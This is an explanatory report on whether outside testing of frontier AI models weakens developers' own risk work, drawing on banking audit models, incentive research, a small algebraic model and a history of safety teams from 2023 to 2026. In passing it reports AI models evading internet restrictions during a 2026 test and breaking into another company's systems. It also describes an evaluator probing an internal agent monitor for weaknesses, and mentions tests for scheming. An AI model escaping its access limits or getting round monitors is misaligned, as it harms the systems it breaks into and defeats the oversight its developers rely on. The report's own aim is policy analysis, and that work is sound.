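# Does external testing of AI weaken developers' own responsibility for risk?

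## External testing, internal responsibility and the claim that one weakens the other

Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models for dangerous abilities. Since 2023, government institutes and private research groups have tested many of the same models, and since 2026 so have outside evaluators working in a company's offices. External testing means any test, review or audit of this kind by a body outside the developer.

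External testers and the developer staff who work with them describe external testing as an addition to what developers do themselves. But a company that knows somebody else is checking may check less, or it may keep checking but stop worrying once the outsider has found nothing.

### Risk work inside the company and tests from outside

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, developers' own teams assess risk in two steps. They first ask whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards, test whether the safeguards hold, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Developers publish the thresholds and promised responses in a policy called a safety framework, and report results in a system card, a document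 released with the model.

AI models can also cause harm before they are released. Developers now use their strongest models internally as agents that write code and run experiments, so somebody has to monitor those agents, limit what they can access and respond when one escapes those limits. In 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

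Testing is only part of owning a risk. Internal ownership here means that a company's own managers look for the risks they create, decide what is acceptable, pay for safeguards and answer for the outcome.

The best-known government tester is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all worked with it. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the country's standards agency.

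Private evaluators test models by agreement with the developer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company arranged outside tests of GPT-5 that covered areas including long unsupervised tasks, scheming, planning biology lab work and offensive hacking. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task an AI system can complete alone, supplied one of the tests, and SecureBio supplied another, on virology. OpenAI offers to pay such evaluators, says no payment depends on the result, and reviews what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy.

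An embedded evaluator has deeper access, close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the earliest example to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Developers mostly still decide when to invite outside testers. As Charnock and colleagues point out, OpenAI promises in its framework to seek independent evaluation "when available and feasible", while Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate". That wording leaves the main duty with the company, but it also lets the company pick the tests it would find most convenient to share.

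### Three lines, and the proposal for a fourth

Banks and other large firms have long used the three lines model to assign responsibility for risk. Managers who build and sell the product are responsible for the risk their work creates. Separate risk and compliance staff help and challenge those managers. Internal auditors, who report to the board rather than to management, check the work of both groups. The usual diagrams show outside auditors and regulators to one side of the three lines.

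*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could divide responsibility for risk. Research leads and product managers would be responsible for managing it, and would answer to the executive in charge of research or products. Risk, legal and compliance teams would support and question them, and internal audit would tell the board whether these arrangements worked. Big technology firms already had internal auditors, who mostly ignored harm to society at large, while smaller AI laboratories usually had no internal auditors.

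Part of his case rests on a common failure, in which two teams each assume that the other is handling a risk. An outside tester could become the second team. He thought outside auditors could not do internal audit's job because they lack context, companies may withhold sensitive material from them, and they see the firm at only one moment. He wanted both kinds of audit. He also conceded that no good study shows the three lines model reduces risk in any industry, so its popularity is weak evidence at best that it works.

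*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed proposal for internal audit at AI companies. It would have auditors examine three levels: the model itself, the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response) and governance, meaning who may approve a release and who may override a safeguard. Findings about governance stay accurate longest, while those about the model go out of date fastest because new ways of breaking its safeguards keep appearing.

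Gomez and colleagues also describe how narrow outside assurance still was. Developers commissioned tests of particular capabilities and safeguards and bought standard security certificates, but the researchers found little evidence that anyone outside was checking governance or whether companies kept to their own frameworks. This limits the worry that external testing weakens internal responsibility, since a manager cannot rely on an outside check of release decisions if there isn't one. But it also adds to the worry, because people may treat a good result on the parts outsiders can see as assurance about the parts they can't.

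The proposal lets a company outsource some or all of its internal audit, so an "internal" check may involve people from another firm. The check is still internal because they work for the board, on a plan the board has approved.

The idea of adding a fourth line of defence comes from banking. After the 2007–09 financial crisis, *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) reviewed how the three existing lines had failed. Banks paid traders for making profits, not for controlling risk. Risk staff lacked independence, and often the expertise to challenge traders. At Société Générale, Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year while back-office and risk departments opened several inquiries and accepted his untruthful answers. At UBS, internal auditors found weak controls at the desk trading mortgage derivatives but took months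 to finalise their report.

They proposed counting external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line. These bodies would stay legally outside the bank but have a defined role in its system of internal control, and would share more information with its internal auditors. The proposal has some merit, since Kerviel's colleagues might have pushed harder if someone independent had backed them.

In the original model, each line is a group inside the firm with its own duty to manage or check risk, and all of them answer to one board. The trouble with calling a supervisor a fourth line is that it suggests the supervisor has taken on a share of the firm's duty. A manager who counts lines before a decision now finds four instead of three, though the fourth cannot hire the bank's staff or run its trading desk. Critics of the three lines model had already complained that duties spread over several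 groups can end up belonging to nobody. Arndorfer and Minto themselves noted that outside controls might push regulatory issues to the centre of a firm and shape how it governs itself.

This shows where a misunderstanding could start, but not that relabelling an outsider changes what anyone does. In AI, OpenAI similarly calls third-party assessors an "independent layer", and AISI has called itself a "secondary check".

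### Two claims that need different evidence

"External testing weakens internal responsibility" can mean that developers do less of their own risk work because someone else is doing some of it, which economists call crowding out. Evidence for this would come from comparing developers' effort, measured by safety staff, spending, computing time and the number and depth of internal tests, before and after outside testing began or between similar companies with and without it.

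A fall in effort may be harmless, though. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" among the proper uses of outsiders, meaning that they add expertise or people a developer lacks. A company that drops its own weak virology test because SecureBio has a better one is making less effort, but it still takes responsibility for the risk if its managers decide what the score means and act on it. Effort can also fall without anyone becoming complacent. Charnock and colleagues warn that embedded assessments take up developers' time and "may slow or displace other work".

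In the other version, sufficiency, developers keep their teams and their tests but treat a passed outside test, or compliance with a rule, as proof that nothing more need be done. This would not show up in headcounts, since a company could double its safety team and still let a clean outside report settle every argument. The evidence has to come from decisions, such as whether managers looked into dangers that the outside test had left out, whether they ever held back a model on their own findings when the outside tester had found nothing, and whether they shifted responsibility to the tester after an accident.

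External tests of AI rarely produce a pass that a developer could point to. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'", that its evaluations are not comprehensive, and that it is not responsible for the release decisions of the companies it tests. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also says that the science was too young for outside tests to serve as certification. Both texts predate the institute's change of name in February 2025, so they show its early position and may not reflect its present view. A developer who treated an AISI report as a certificate would have been contradicting AISI's explicit statements. People do misread test results in this way, which is presumably why AISI included the warning.

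METR had a small version of this problem early on, when some people thought it had audited GPT-4 and Claude. METR publicly denied this. Its work had been an informal pilot under a confidentiality agreement. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect release. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had access to the final version. METR's access has grown a great deal since, as the Anthropic exercise shows.

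### The claim that outside tests strengthen inside ones

The people who run and commission these tests have fairly consistently taken the opposite view. AISI wrote that independent evaluations "complement developers' internal evaluations" and called them critical to "incentivising best efforts at improving safety". The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes and corporate governance. OpenAI describes outside assessors as working "alongside our internal work" and guarding against "self-confirmation". If outside checks do raise a company's own effort, the effect is called crowding in.

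In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have deep access to confidential information and to examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. They expect good auditing to improve safety, but warn that it could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Developers would then be treating a passed audit as sufficient.

These are statements of purpose by interested parties. The Forum's members are the companies being tested, AISI exists to test them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work at METR or Apollo Research, another private evaluator. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though they may still be right.

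OpenAI gives one example of crowding in, where outside review improved a company's own test. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to give dangerous help with biology or hacking. Outsiders mostly lacked the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked them to criticise its method instead. It changed the final procedure on their advice, published which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. This is only one case, and OpenAI itself chose and reported it.

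METR's findings at Anthropic show that an outsider can see what insiders missed. They are more difficult to interpret as evidence about internal responsibility, because the number of vulnerabilities doesn't show whether Anthropic's own staff then searched harder or waited for the next visit.

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence make a different complaint about evaluations, which is often confused with this one. They argue that testing has absorbed money and talent that should have gone into passing laws. Their concern is lost effort by activists and funders, not by developers' risk teams. Defenders reply that evaluators helped such laws to pass, and that a working body of testers makes binding rules easier to write. The two disputes overlap when the same campaigners say that testing shifts the burden of proof, so that outsiders must show a model is dangerous when its developer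 ought to show it is safe. If developers also came to believe the burden was on outsiders, they would take less responsibility for risk, whether or not the laws passed.

### Where evidence can come from

No published study appears to have measured either crowding out or sufficiency at AI companies. The nearest recent work consists of proposals for designing audits and embedded assessments. Such a study would be hard to do because there are only a handful of frontier developers, most of the relevant budgets are private, and companies that invite testers in may well have been more careful already. Outside testing also grew in the same years as the models' abilities and the companies' revenues, either of which could increase safety spending on its own.

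The AI record from 2023 to 2026 is still the only direct evidence about these companies. It can show whether their visible safety work shrank as government testing grew, and the test accidents of 2026 can show who took responsibility, but neither can show what would have happened without the testers.

Some of the missing evidence comes from older industries in which firms were expected to manage a risk themselves, an outside body checked them, and someone recorded what the firms did next. The strongest evidence on cause comes from studies of firms randomly selected for workplace inspections in California and for a new kind of pollution audit in Gujarat. However, factories differ greatly from AI laboratories, and these studies provide more evidence about injuries and emissions than about what managers believed.

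Banking is a closer parallel. American supervisors run their own stress tests alongside the banks' internal risk models, much as AISI runs its own evaluations alongside a developer's, so the banks' record can show whether firms start copying the examiner. Credit ratings before 2008 can show whether people treat an outside judgment as sufficient, because investors and banks could buy a rating and not assess the risk themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American managers certify financial controls that outside auditors also examine, so researchers can study whether the managers' responsibility is real when one law contains both duties.

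Britain's Robens committee complained in 1972 that too much outside regulation had led people to think of workplace safety as the inspector's business. This is close to the claim that external testing weakens AI developers' own responsibility. The committee had studied the system at length, but it had not measured the effect. Later rules try to correct the problem by making firms write and defend their own safety plans, and their record bears on whether an outside check can add to a firm's duty.

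Treating the legal minimum as the target had its gravest consequences at TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The case can show in detail how that habit works inside a firm, but not how common it is, because investigators look this closely only at companies where something has already gone badly wrong.

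## How an outside check can lower or raise a firm's own effort

Economists, psychologists and nuclear security researchers have described why people take less care when someone else is checking, and why they sometimes take more, though most of this work is not about AI. Much of the evidence comes from individuals such as guards and parents, so it applies to a company only where someone inside it would rely on the tester or worry about the result.

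### Relying on another checker

Engineers make machines more reliable by adding spare parts. If two pumps each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, both will be out of action only one time in a hundred. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding people doesn't work the same way. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites, and he warned that the extra guards could make the sites less secure. One of his reasons was social shirking. Unlike pumps, guards become less careful when they know others are on duty, because they expect a colleague to deal with any trouble.

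Bunn (2004) showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the harm from shirking depends heavily on how much each added guard is assumed to reduce everyone's effectiveness. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards act independently, two are 84% effective together, five are 56% effective and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard cut everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Protection then climbs to about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly afterwards. With a 5% cut, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there. No public data showed which curve was right, but Bunn found Sagan's version implausible because so many sites employ large guard forces.

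A laboratory experiment gives firmer evidence of shirking. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people watched an automated process for failures, either alone or with a partner who had the same job. Those with partners slacked off so much that pairs did no better than one person alone. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs then did better. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an outside report that separates the flaws the company had already found from those it had missed.

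Firms can also rely on each other's safety work without being lazy. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. Both can add safety, and in the simplest version they share revenue that grows with the final level of safety. Without regulation, the second company adds the same amount of safety however safe the model already is, so any safety the developer adds carries through in full to the final product and increases the developer's revenue.

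Suppose a regulator requires only the second company to reach a modest minimum. That company must then bring the product up to the minimum, however little the developer has done. The developer gains nothing by doing more, so it cuts back, and the product can end up less safe than with no rule. If the regulator sets suitable minimums for both companies, safety and performance can both improve. Unlike the second company, an outside tester finds flaws but doesn't repair them. The incentive is still similar, because the developer does less when someone else has to deal with what it leaves undone.

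### When a penalty looks like a price

Outside checks often come with penalties, and a small penalty can make behaviour worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that closed at four o'clock. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the child. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then began to charge 10 shekels per child (about $2.70) for a delay of ten minutes or more, which was less than a babysitter earned in an hour. After twelve weeks, these centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

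| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never did | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations but said they couldn't tell from their data which was right. Before the fine, parents may have felt that they were imposing on a teacher's kindness when they came late, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may have been punctual because they didn't know whether the centre might expel their child if they were late too often, and the fine led them to think that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced.

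The second explanation applies more easily to AI companies. Managers who have never had a bad outside report may expect one to be a disaster. If the first bad report leads only to a week's delay and a careful paragraph in the system card, they learn that missing a flaw has minor consequences.

The Haifa result doesn't show that penalties fail in general. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described similar situations to people in online surveys and found that fines lowered the lateness people expected of themselves. Because the surveys didn't observe what people did, the Haifa field study is still better evidence about behaviour, though it covered only ten day-care centres and a very mild offence.

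### Motivation and attention

The day-care study belongs to a larger literature on intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, surveyed that literature and argued that supervision gives people more to lose by slacking, which makes them work harder, but can also change how much they want to do the work. They care more if they find supervision supportive, and less if they find it controlling and feel that the decision is no longer theirs or that nobody trusts their competence. Effort falls only if the loss of motivation reduces it by more than the discipline raises it.

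Losing motivation is different from relying on another checker. A guard who shirks because someone else is also checking wants the same things as before but sees less need for his own effort, while a person who has lost motivation no longer wants to make the effort.

One of Frey and Jegen's examples is a 1993 Swiss survey about a nuclear waste store. Of the respondents, 50.8% said they would accept one in their own community. When the interviewers added that parliament would pay each resident between 2,500 and 7,500 francs a year, acceptance fell to 24.6%. Money had apparently replaced a sense of duty. But the survey recorded what people said about a payment, which is very different from what a company does about an inspection.

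Barkema's study of 116 managers in Dutch firms in 1985, which Frey and Jegen also describe, is closer to corporate life. It compared the hours managers worked with how regular, formal and well defined their evaluations were. Managers worked fewer hours when their own chief executive supervised them more tightly, but more when a parent company did. Supervision by the board made no clear difference. An outside tester is more like a distant parent company than a manager's own chief executive, so this evidence suggests, if anything, that outside testing would increase effort, although hours are a crude measure of care. An evaluator who spends weeks beside the safety team might have a different effect.

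Researchers still disagree about how much motivation crowding matters in practice, according to *Theory and evidence in psychology and economics about motivation crowding out*, a later survey. Frey and Jegen report that one group of psychologists reviewed the laboratory experiments and called the effect "largely a myth". Another group then reviewed 68 experiments and found that rewards reliably undermined motivation, provided the task was interesting. Frey and Jegen concede that we shouldn't expect much crowding out in firms that face competition. The theory is therefore a poor guide to a company's safety budget. It may be more useful for understanding individual safety researchers, some of whom presumably took the job because the risks worried them.

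A company can also work as hard as before but on the wrong things. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's records and systems of control instead of its actual work. Organisations respond by building records and systems that auditors can examine. Sometimes these have little effect on the work itself. In other cases, staff come to treat what an auditor can check as the real job. An AI developer in this position would work hard on the dangers that outsiders measure, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and neglect dangers that nobody has a test for.

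*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how checks could reduce a reviewer's own effort in software teams where AI agents write code and a person approves it. Seeing that an automatic check has passed takes much less time than reading the code. If managers add more checks but give the reviewer no more time, the reviewer looks at more check results and less code, even if every check is accurate. The argument depends on the reviewer's time staying fixed. Outside testers have their own staff, so they increase the total time people spend on a model. But the managers who decide on its release may still have only an hour to meet, and a summary of an outside test is easier to read than the company's own raw results.

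### Why effort might rise

A firm has an obvious reason to work harder if an outsider might expose its failings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) predicts that third-party assessment will give developers an incentive to make their models safer. This works only if a bad result has consequences for the developer. A developer has little to fear from a tester who reports privately and has no say over release, as was the case when METR first tested GPT-4.

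Firms may also do too little because they don't know about a danger. Outside testers can help because they far outnumber a company's own testers and come from more varied backgrounds, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that AISI and CAISI found before models were released and that the developers then fixed. The fixes were extra safety work, at least on those models, but we can't tell from them whether the developers searched harder for similar problems the next time. Reassuring information can also reduce effort, and sometimes it should, since there's no point in searching forever for a flaw that good testers have failed to find.

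An outside check could also strengthen safety staff in arguments with their own managers. Brundage and colleagues worry that people inside a company can find the possibility of failure hard to think about, or at least to mention, and they see independent auditors as a counterweight. Bunn's reply to Sagan offers a good parallel from nuclear security. Guards at some American nuclear plants felt so outgunned that they said they would probably run from a terrorist attack. With enough colleagues to win the fight, they would have had a reason to stay. Safety staff who expect to lose every argument about a release may likewise stop arguing, and an outside report supporting their concerns might change that. This is plausible but rests only on an analogy. The same report could also weaken their position if managers answered a worried researcher by saying that AISI had already checked.

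### A small model of the firm's choice

The simple algebraic model below shows when a firm's fear of being caught outweighs its temptation to rely on the tester. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a product has one dangerous flaw. The firm finds it with probability p, and the search costs k × p², so each further gain in p costs more than the last. If the firm misses the flaw, an outsider independently catches it with probability q. A flaw that escapes them both costs the firm L, in lawsuits or lost customers for example. A flaw that the outsider catches costs the firm F, which could be a delay, a fine or a bad headline. The firm's expected total cost is:

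k × p² + (1 − p) × [(1 − q)L + qF]

The part in square brackets is the average cost to the firm of missing the flaw, so it is also the marginal benefit of p. The firm keeps searching until the marginal cost, 2kp, has risen to the same level. This gives:

p = [(1 − q)L + qF] / 2k

A better outside test raises q, which shifts weight from L to F. If being caught costs less than letting the flaw escape (F below L), the outside test makes a miss cheaper and the firm searches less. If being caught costs more, the firm searches harder. With k = 60 and L = 100, the results are:

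| Situation | q | F | Firm's effort, p | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside test | 0 | – | 0.83 | 16.7% |
| Being caught costs the firm nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 | 26.7% |
| Being caught costs more than an escape | 0.2 | 150 | 0.92 | 6.7% |
| Being caught costs nothing, and the firm thinks q is 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.42 | 46.7% |

In the second row, more flaws escape with a tester than without one, which is the case that critics of external testing have in mind. Escapes keep rising as the tester improves, until it catches 40% of what the firm misses (q = 0.4). They then fall, but return to their original level only when the tester catches 80%.

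The last row gives a numerical example of sufficiency. The tester is no worse than in the second row, but the firm overrates it and nearly half of all flaws get through. Conte and Jacobs start from the same idea in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, that people's effort depends on how reliable they believe the other checks to be. This gives AISI a practical reason to keep saying that its evaluations are not comprehensive.

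In the third row, the firm would rather the flaw escape than have the outsider catch it. That makes it work hard, but also gives it a reason to keep the tester out. In this model, a firm gains from a better tester only when F is below L, which is exactly when the tester lowers the firm's effort. A firm free to choose would therefore invite the tests that let it work less and refuse the ones that would make it work harder. Real developers have other reasons to invite testers, such as protecting their reputation or learning something, but the result is still awkward for a system in which developers mostly decide when to invite them.

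Less effort by the firm does not always leave the public worse off. Suppose searching is more expensive (k = 100), being caught costs the firm a little (F = 10) and the tester is good (q = 0.5). The firm's effort falls from 0.50 to 0.275, yet escapes fall from 50% to 36%, because the tester catches more flaws than the firm stops finding. If being caught costs nothing, a slightly effective tester increases escapes when the firm was finding more than half its flaws before the tester arrived, and reduces them when it was finding less than half.

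In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) reached a similar result for a team of equal checkers who all suffer the same punishment if an error gets through. Each new checker makes all the others less careful, but the team still becomes more reliable if the marginal cost of care falls steeply enough as effort falls. With the cost formula used above, the threshold is again one half.

### What the model leaves out

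The biggest omission is harm that the firm doesn't bear, because L counts only the firm's own loss. If an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the damage would fall on strangers, and the developer might go bankrupt long before it had paid for it. Suppose an escaped flaw costs the firm 100 and everybody else 900. Moving from the first row of the table to the second saves the firm 5 in search costs and expected losses combined, but raises the expected harm to everybody else from 150 to 240. The firm could still sincerely call the arrangement a success. A regulator who cannot make the firm pay for all that harm after an accident could instead set F high, so that the penalty for failing a test takes the place of payment for the damage.

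The model also assumes that the firm and the outsider miss flaws independently. If they use the same tests, they will probably miss the same things, and the real q will be lower than it looks. Sagan similarly worried about common-mode error among guards, where a single fault defeats every layer of protection at once. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force to test Sagan's ideas and found that common-mode error could make security worse as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made that problem worse. The simulation took its assumptions from Sagan, so it tests whether his reasoning is consistent more than whether real guards behave that way.

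Information from outsiders could change the result in the firm's favour. If the tester's methods made the firm's own search cheaper, so that k fell from 60 to 50, the firm would find 80% of flaws even with F at zero. Only 16% would escape, slightly fewer than with no tester.

The model holds the outsider's effort fixed, but that effort could fall too. Testers with three weeks and a long list may skip whatever the developer says it has already covered. Those things go unchecked if the developer also skipped them because it expected the testers to check them.

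## Frontier developers' safety work as government testing grew, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 governments had barely begun to test AI models. Testing then grew in the US and Europe until 2026, when the US government stopped publishing its findings. If outside tests lead developers to do less, the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta over the same years should show some sign of it.

### How government testing grew, then faltered in America

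Britain and the United States both announced their institutes in November 2023. The American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic promised it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, it and Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in 2025, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

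AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) gives CAISSI's budget as $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of what AISI receives, which puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million.

In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. In May the centre announced plans to work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, and the White House told it to take the announcement down. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said the centre was still testing models for the government's own use.

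President Trump had signed that order on 2 June, creating a second, more secretive kind of test. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies build a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to selected "trusted partners". The White House finished the framework by its August deadline. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that no company has to take part. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had not disclosed the document, the measures or the starting date.

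CAISSI did not recover. Its next director resigned after a few months, and in November the head of its parent institute was still filling in. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. AP wrote that by November CAISSI's staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

### Little to lean on in 2024

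In 2024 most developers had no outside tester to leave safety work to, according to *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked their safety practices. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access to any model since. The only recent case on the public record was Google DeepMind, which had shared Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including AISI. Those testers got a version with its safety training in place and could not fine-tune it, or train it further, to see what it could do without its usual restraints. OpenAI's safety framework did not mention outside evaluations before release.

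Several of the best-known cuts to safety teams came in 2023 and 2024, when there was very little outside testing to take their place. Outside testing is no longer so scarce, as OpenAI's list of outside tests for GPT-5 shows.

The same page has two hints about what developers thought of outside testers. An employee of one laboratory had told a reader that the testers were very slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its own models' abilities. This is second-hand and anonymous, but someone who believes it has no reason to leave work to outsiders. Anthropic had said that working with METR took "significant science and engineering support on our end", so by its account the outside test added to its work without saving it any.

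### Safety teams, computing power and testing time

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share.

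Even if a developer kept a promise to give safety work 20% of the computing power it had in 2023, that amount would become a smaller share of its total as the total grew. If its computing power tripled every year, the share would be less than 1% by 2026.

Testing time fell as well. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, where they had once had months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. Either way, the outside testers lost time along with the staff, as would happen with a rushed release. If OpenAI had been handing work over to the outside testers, they should have had at least as much time as before.

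The table sets these changes beside others at the four companies.

| Date | Developer | Change | Reason given in public | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Creates Superalignment team and promises it 20% of computing power secured so far | Future systems may be hard to control | Self-reported |
| November 2023 | Meta | Breaks up its Responsible AI team and moves most of the staff to generative AI | Bringing staff closer to products | Press; Meta confirmed |
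| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolves Superalignment; promised computing power reportedly never arrived | Spreading the work across research teams | OpenAI confirmed the closure; unnamed insiders on computing power |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Its AGI safety team says it grew 39% in 2023 and 37% so far in 2024 | None | Self-reported |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Disbands its AGI Readiness team | Its head left to work independently | The departing head |
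| April 2025 | OpenAI | Cuts testing time from months to days | Competition (insiders); automation (OpenAI) | Press, unnamed insiders |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Lets itself relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar ones | Competition | Self-reported |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Extends its safety framework to manipulation and to models that resist control | Newly studied risks | Self-reported |
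| February 2026 | OpenAI | Disbands its small Mission Alignment team | Routine reorganisation | Press; OpenAI confirmed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its pledge to pause | Competitors would carry on regardless | Self-reported |

Nobody cited outside testing as the reason for a cut, but this is weak evidence that it played no part, since a company that had stopped checking for a danger because AISI was checking for it would be unlikely to say so. The timing is stronger evidence. Meta broke up its team in the month the two institutes began, before they could have taken over any of its work. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team three months before it signed with the American institute, and no outside tester was offering to do that team's long-range research.

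The one clear case of growth, Google DeepMind's safety team, is also hard to interpret. The team reported how fast it grew but not how fast the rest of the company did, so its share of the company may have shrunk. Dissolving a team does not necessarily reduce safety work, since its members may continue the same work under another manager.

Outside testing could weaken a developer by competing with it for staff, an effect these figures would miss. Miles Brundage, who headed OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, later argued for outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. CAISSI's director, who served only briefly, came from Anthropic. Two cases don't establish a trend, and testers lose staff to developers too, so a proper study would have to count moves in both directions.

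### Safety frameworks and the scope of internal tests

In its original safety framework, from 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense while its rivals raced ahead. OpenAI's April 2025 change followed similar reasoning.

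The same rewrite at Anthropic put more weight on regular risk reports, which outsiders may review. Anthropic appeared to trade a limit on itself for more scrutiny, though it did not present the change that way, and the scrutiny has been patchy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors to Anthropic's board, can demand an outside review of these reports. It had not asked for one of the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least do so next time.

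Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people making them. As The Next Web reported, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and Anthropic judges that its models fall short of that. In the system card for its June 2026 models, Anthropic admitted that this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

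The range of internal tests, however, has widened a great deal. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 reported a test, run by METR (then called ARC Evals), of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. By the end of that year, OpenAI had listed autonomy among the dangers it would itself test for. Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, included simulated temptations to misbehave, attempts to read the model's internal workings, and monitoring of how staff and pilot customers used it. This is the opposite of what one would expect from crowding out, though the models had also become far more capable, which gave developers more to worry about.

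Testing can become wider without becoming stronger. Anthropic's models now score so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that those tests can no longer show the models' limits. MCNAIR's reviewers, who examined Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, could find no automated test of expert-level biological weapons work newer than one from May. They wanted new tests, more trials with people, and independent risk assessments.

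Anthropic's evidence was thin both on biological risks, which AISI and CAISI work on, and on whether AI could automate research, which has concerned governments much less. Government testing might have crowded out the company's own work on biological risks, but that is a weaker explanation for the gap on automated research. Models becoming too capable for the existing tests would explain both gaps.

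### What Anthropic changed after METR's reviews

METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports between August 2025 and May 2026. These reviews are the most detailed record of how a developer responds when an outsider questions its work. In a risk report, Anthropic argues that the danger from a particular model is low. METR read unpublished material, questioned staff, and graded its objections as minor, significant or critical.

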